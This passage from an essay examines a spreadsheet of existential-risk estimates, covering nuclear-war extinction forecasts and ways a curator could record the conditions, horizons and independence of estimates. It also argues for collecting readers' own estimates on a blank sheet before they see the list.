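The forecasts for other dates imply that the yearly risk rises about tenfold, from about 0.00012% up to 2030 to 0.0013% between 2050 and 2100. The single figure of 0.074% doesn't show this rise, and spreading it evenly over 78 years would give 0.008% by 2030, eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The forecasts are medians, so the pattern may not match any one person's view, but a curator could see from them that the constant-rate formula is a poor choice here.

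The conditions field matters because the danger depends on how many nuclear weapons exist. Aird's *Appendix* quotes Carl Shulman's argument that an all-out war could become much more likely to cause extinction if arsenals grew. The world had over 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and Shulman calculated that the United States and China could build far more if they spent as large a share of their economies on weapons as in the 1950s. The 31 superforecasters who answered a separate question expected about 13,500 warheads in 2040. Two estimates of the risk by 2100 therefore measure different things if one assumes today's arsenals and the other allows for an arms race.

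With fields like these, readers wouldn't mistake Ord's figure for an estimate of extinction, compare a yearly risk with a risk per century, or think the estimator had stated a number that the curator got by multiplying. Software could reject a probability of 4,150% and distinguish a "Yes" that meant disaster from one that meant survival. Anyone who copied only the first row would still lose the rest, but a curator could make this less likely by putting the outcome and horizon in the same cell as the number.

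Other faults would remain. Many old entries could never be completed, because nobody recorded which estimates Leslie or Rees had seen. A curator should write "unknown" in those cells, so that readers can tell a missing fact from an unchecked one. The format would also take time to fill in, because someone would have to read properly the sources for 25 main-sheet entries, which Aird had not fully read by May 2020. No format would make the estimators more independent, bring in people who never publish a number, or provide evidence about extinction that doesn't exist.

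### Why the blank sheet comes first

Recording which estimates someone had seen is useful, but it is better to ask for their own estimates before they have seen any. Aird's post makes this possible by putting a blank sheet before the list. Readers who fill in the sheet first can compare their answers with the list and change their minds. If they read the list first, they can't find out what they would have said without it.

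Aird also encouraged people to share their own estimates and to note how they had reached them, which earlier estimates they remembered, and whether they had those in mind. He thought it might be valuable to pool these answers and track how independent they seemed. A reader replied that Metaculus already did basically this. Aird agreed that its questions were relevant, but said he wanted others answered too, such as how likely a lasting dystopia is.

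The blank sheet helps less than it could. Aird thought most of his readers had probably already seen a handful of estimates, so it is most useful for hazards whose estimates are less well known. It also reaches only people who arrive through the post, because the spreadsheet's front page links to the post but not to the blank sheet. Someone who follows a direct link to the database sees the estimates without being asked for their own.

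A curator could fix this by putting a blank sheet for visitors' own estimates on the front page. The curator could also measure how strongly the list influences readers by asking a random half of visitors for estimates before they see it and the other half afterwards, then comparing the two groups. Asking some people for percentages and others for odds would show how much the units matter. Neither test requires knowing the true risk, because both measure only how the compilation changes people's answers.
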